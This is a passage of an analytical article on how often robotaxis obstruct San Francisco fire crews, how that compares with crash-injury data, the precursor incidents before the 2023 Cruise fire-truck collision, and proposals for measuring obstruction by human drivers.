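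The interference rate of 17 does not show that interference is 40 times as common as injury, and it cannot be subtracted from the safety benefit. An injury crash has already caused harm, whereas blocking a fire engine creates a risk that usually leads to no harm. The two rates also cover different companies and cities, and there is no equivalent interference rate for human drivers.

Combining them would require knowing how often a blocked crew leads to an injury or death that would not otherwise have occurred. If one in 1,000 incidents led to such a death, 17 incidents per million miles would mean 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, more than the US average of about 1.3 for all driving. If one in 100,000 did, the result would be 0.017, which is negligible. The San Francisco record cannot be used to determine which assumption is closer. Even a good estimate would have to leave out the deaths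 that human drivers cause by blocking crews in the same way.

A fair comparison of robotaxis and human drivers would report both how often they injure people in crashes and how often they obstruct emergency vehicles, because a robotaxi fleet can injure fewer people and still be worse at getting out of a fire engine's way.

### Early warnings or noise

The companies' case for concentrating on crashes is stronger than the city usually acknowledged. Road safety policy is meant to prevent crashes with injuries, and an injury is easier to verify than a firefighter's estimate of a delay. In the commission's proceeding, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox pointed out that state rules require a car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition. A stop can therefore mean that a safety feature worked. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, argued that data on these stops had no relevance to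 safety, which goes too far because a stop can block an ambulance.

The city replied that serious crashes are too rare for regulators to wait for them. At the US average, human drivers would cause about 0.05 deaths in 4 million miles, so a fleet with no deaths over that distance could still have a death rate several times higher than theirs. SFCTA argued that regulators should also look at minor crashes, near misses and interference. It added that all the cars in a fleet use the same driving software, so the software's strengths and errors both multiply as the fleet grows.

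Koopman has made a similar point for years. He led the drafting of UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles that calls for safety performance indicators. These are measurements that test the claims in a company's safety case, the structured argument that its vehicle is safe enough. If a company claims that its cars keep clear of active fire scenes, each intrusion is evidence against the claim, even if no one is hurt. California's 2026 rules require companies to describe a safety case, so incident data can now be used this way in the permit process.

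The fire truck crash of 17 August 2023 gives the early-warning argument some support, because the San Francisco Fire Department file contains earlier reports of Cruise cars moving into intersections as fire vehicles crossed. In June 2022, a car went through a stop sign toward Engine 9, which had its lights and siren on, before stopping in the intersection. On 25 April 2023, other traffic was stopped as Truck 3 crossed Geary Street on Polk Street, but a Cruise car kept lurching forward.

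The closest parallel was on 11 June, nine weeks before a Cruise car and a fire truck collided a few blocks away. Truck 3 was crossing Leavenworth Street against a red light at about 10 mph, with its lights and siren on. Drivers in the lanes on either side stopped before the intersection, but the Cruise car in the center lane did not slow until it was in the intersection. It stopped a few feet from the truck's rear wheels.

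None of those three events was a crash, so none belonged in the federal data. A regulator who had read the reports together would have had good reason to ask Cruise how its cars handled a fire truck running a red light. But precursors are easy to find after a crash. The file also contains dozens of reports of blocked streets that led to no collision, and a few near misses can't show how well such events predict crashes.

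A proper test would check whether periods with more interference per mile are followed by more crashes per mile, after allowing for software changes and fleet growth. The California Public Utilities Commission seems to accept in principle that such a link could exist, since it wrote in its decision that details of incidents without a collision may serve as leading indicators. Combining its stoppage data with the federal crash reports could make part of the test possible.

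A company could reduce its stoppage count in those data by making its cars quicker to proceed, and the resulting near misses with firefighters would not appear as stops. The DMV's hard-braking reports may include some of them, but not a car that narrowly misses a firefighter without braking, as one did outside Station 3 in July 2023. Regulators need records of both stoppages and near misses, or they may reward a company for reducing one while increasing the other.

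### A log for human drivers

Human drivers also block fire engines. The first report in the San Francisco Fire Department file involves a garbage truck as well as a robotaxi. When two Cruise cars held up Truck 3 on Geary Street in March 2023, double-parked cars filled the other side, and the officer wrote that double parking was itself becoming a more common problem. But the department had a form only for automated vehicles. A human driver who blocks an engine and then moves usually leaves no record unless a police officer writes a ticket or there is a collision.

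Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote to San Francisco and California officials asking them to publish better data on crashes involving human drivers. It doubted that those drivers would ever be held to the same standard as robotaxis. The request was reasonable, but better crash data would not show how often human drivers interfere with emergency responders, which is the missing baseline for comparison.

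By Velez's figure, vehicles in San Francisco drive a total of about 6 million miles a day. If human drivers interfered with fire crews as often per mile as robotaxis apparently did, at 17 incidents per million miles, crews would meet about 100 such incidents every day. That isn't obviously impossible in a dense city full of double-parked cars. Without a log, nobody can say whether the real number is 10 or 200, or whether robotaxis interfere more often than human drivers.

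Miles are also a poor basis for the comparison, because a car on an empty street has little chance to block anyone, while one driving downtown at night may meet several fire engines. Failures per encounter is a better measure. Researchers would count every vehicle that a crew has to pass or work around, and record how many get in the way and for how long. The comparison should match streets and times of day, and apply the same threshold to every vehicle, such as 30 seconds in a crew's path.

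Cameras on fire engines would be the most reliable way to measure how often vehicles block crews, because they record every vehicle and don't depend on officers' paperwork. The sample would have to be large. If human drivers blocked a crew in one encounter out of 1,000 and robotaxis in two, reviewers would need about 23,500 encounters with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. They could collect that many encounters with human drivers quickly, but it would take much longer with robotaxis.

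An easier first step would be to expand the department's form to cover any vehicle and have a few busy fire companies, such as Truck 3, fill it in for every obstruction over a few weeks. The data would be rough and the crews would have more paperwork, but the reports would at least show whether robotaxis blocking their way are an unusual problem or a new version of an old one.
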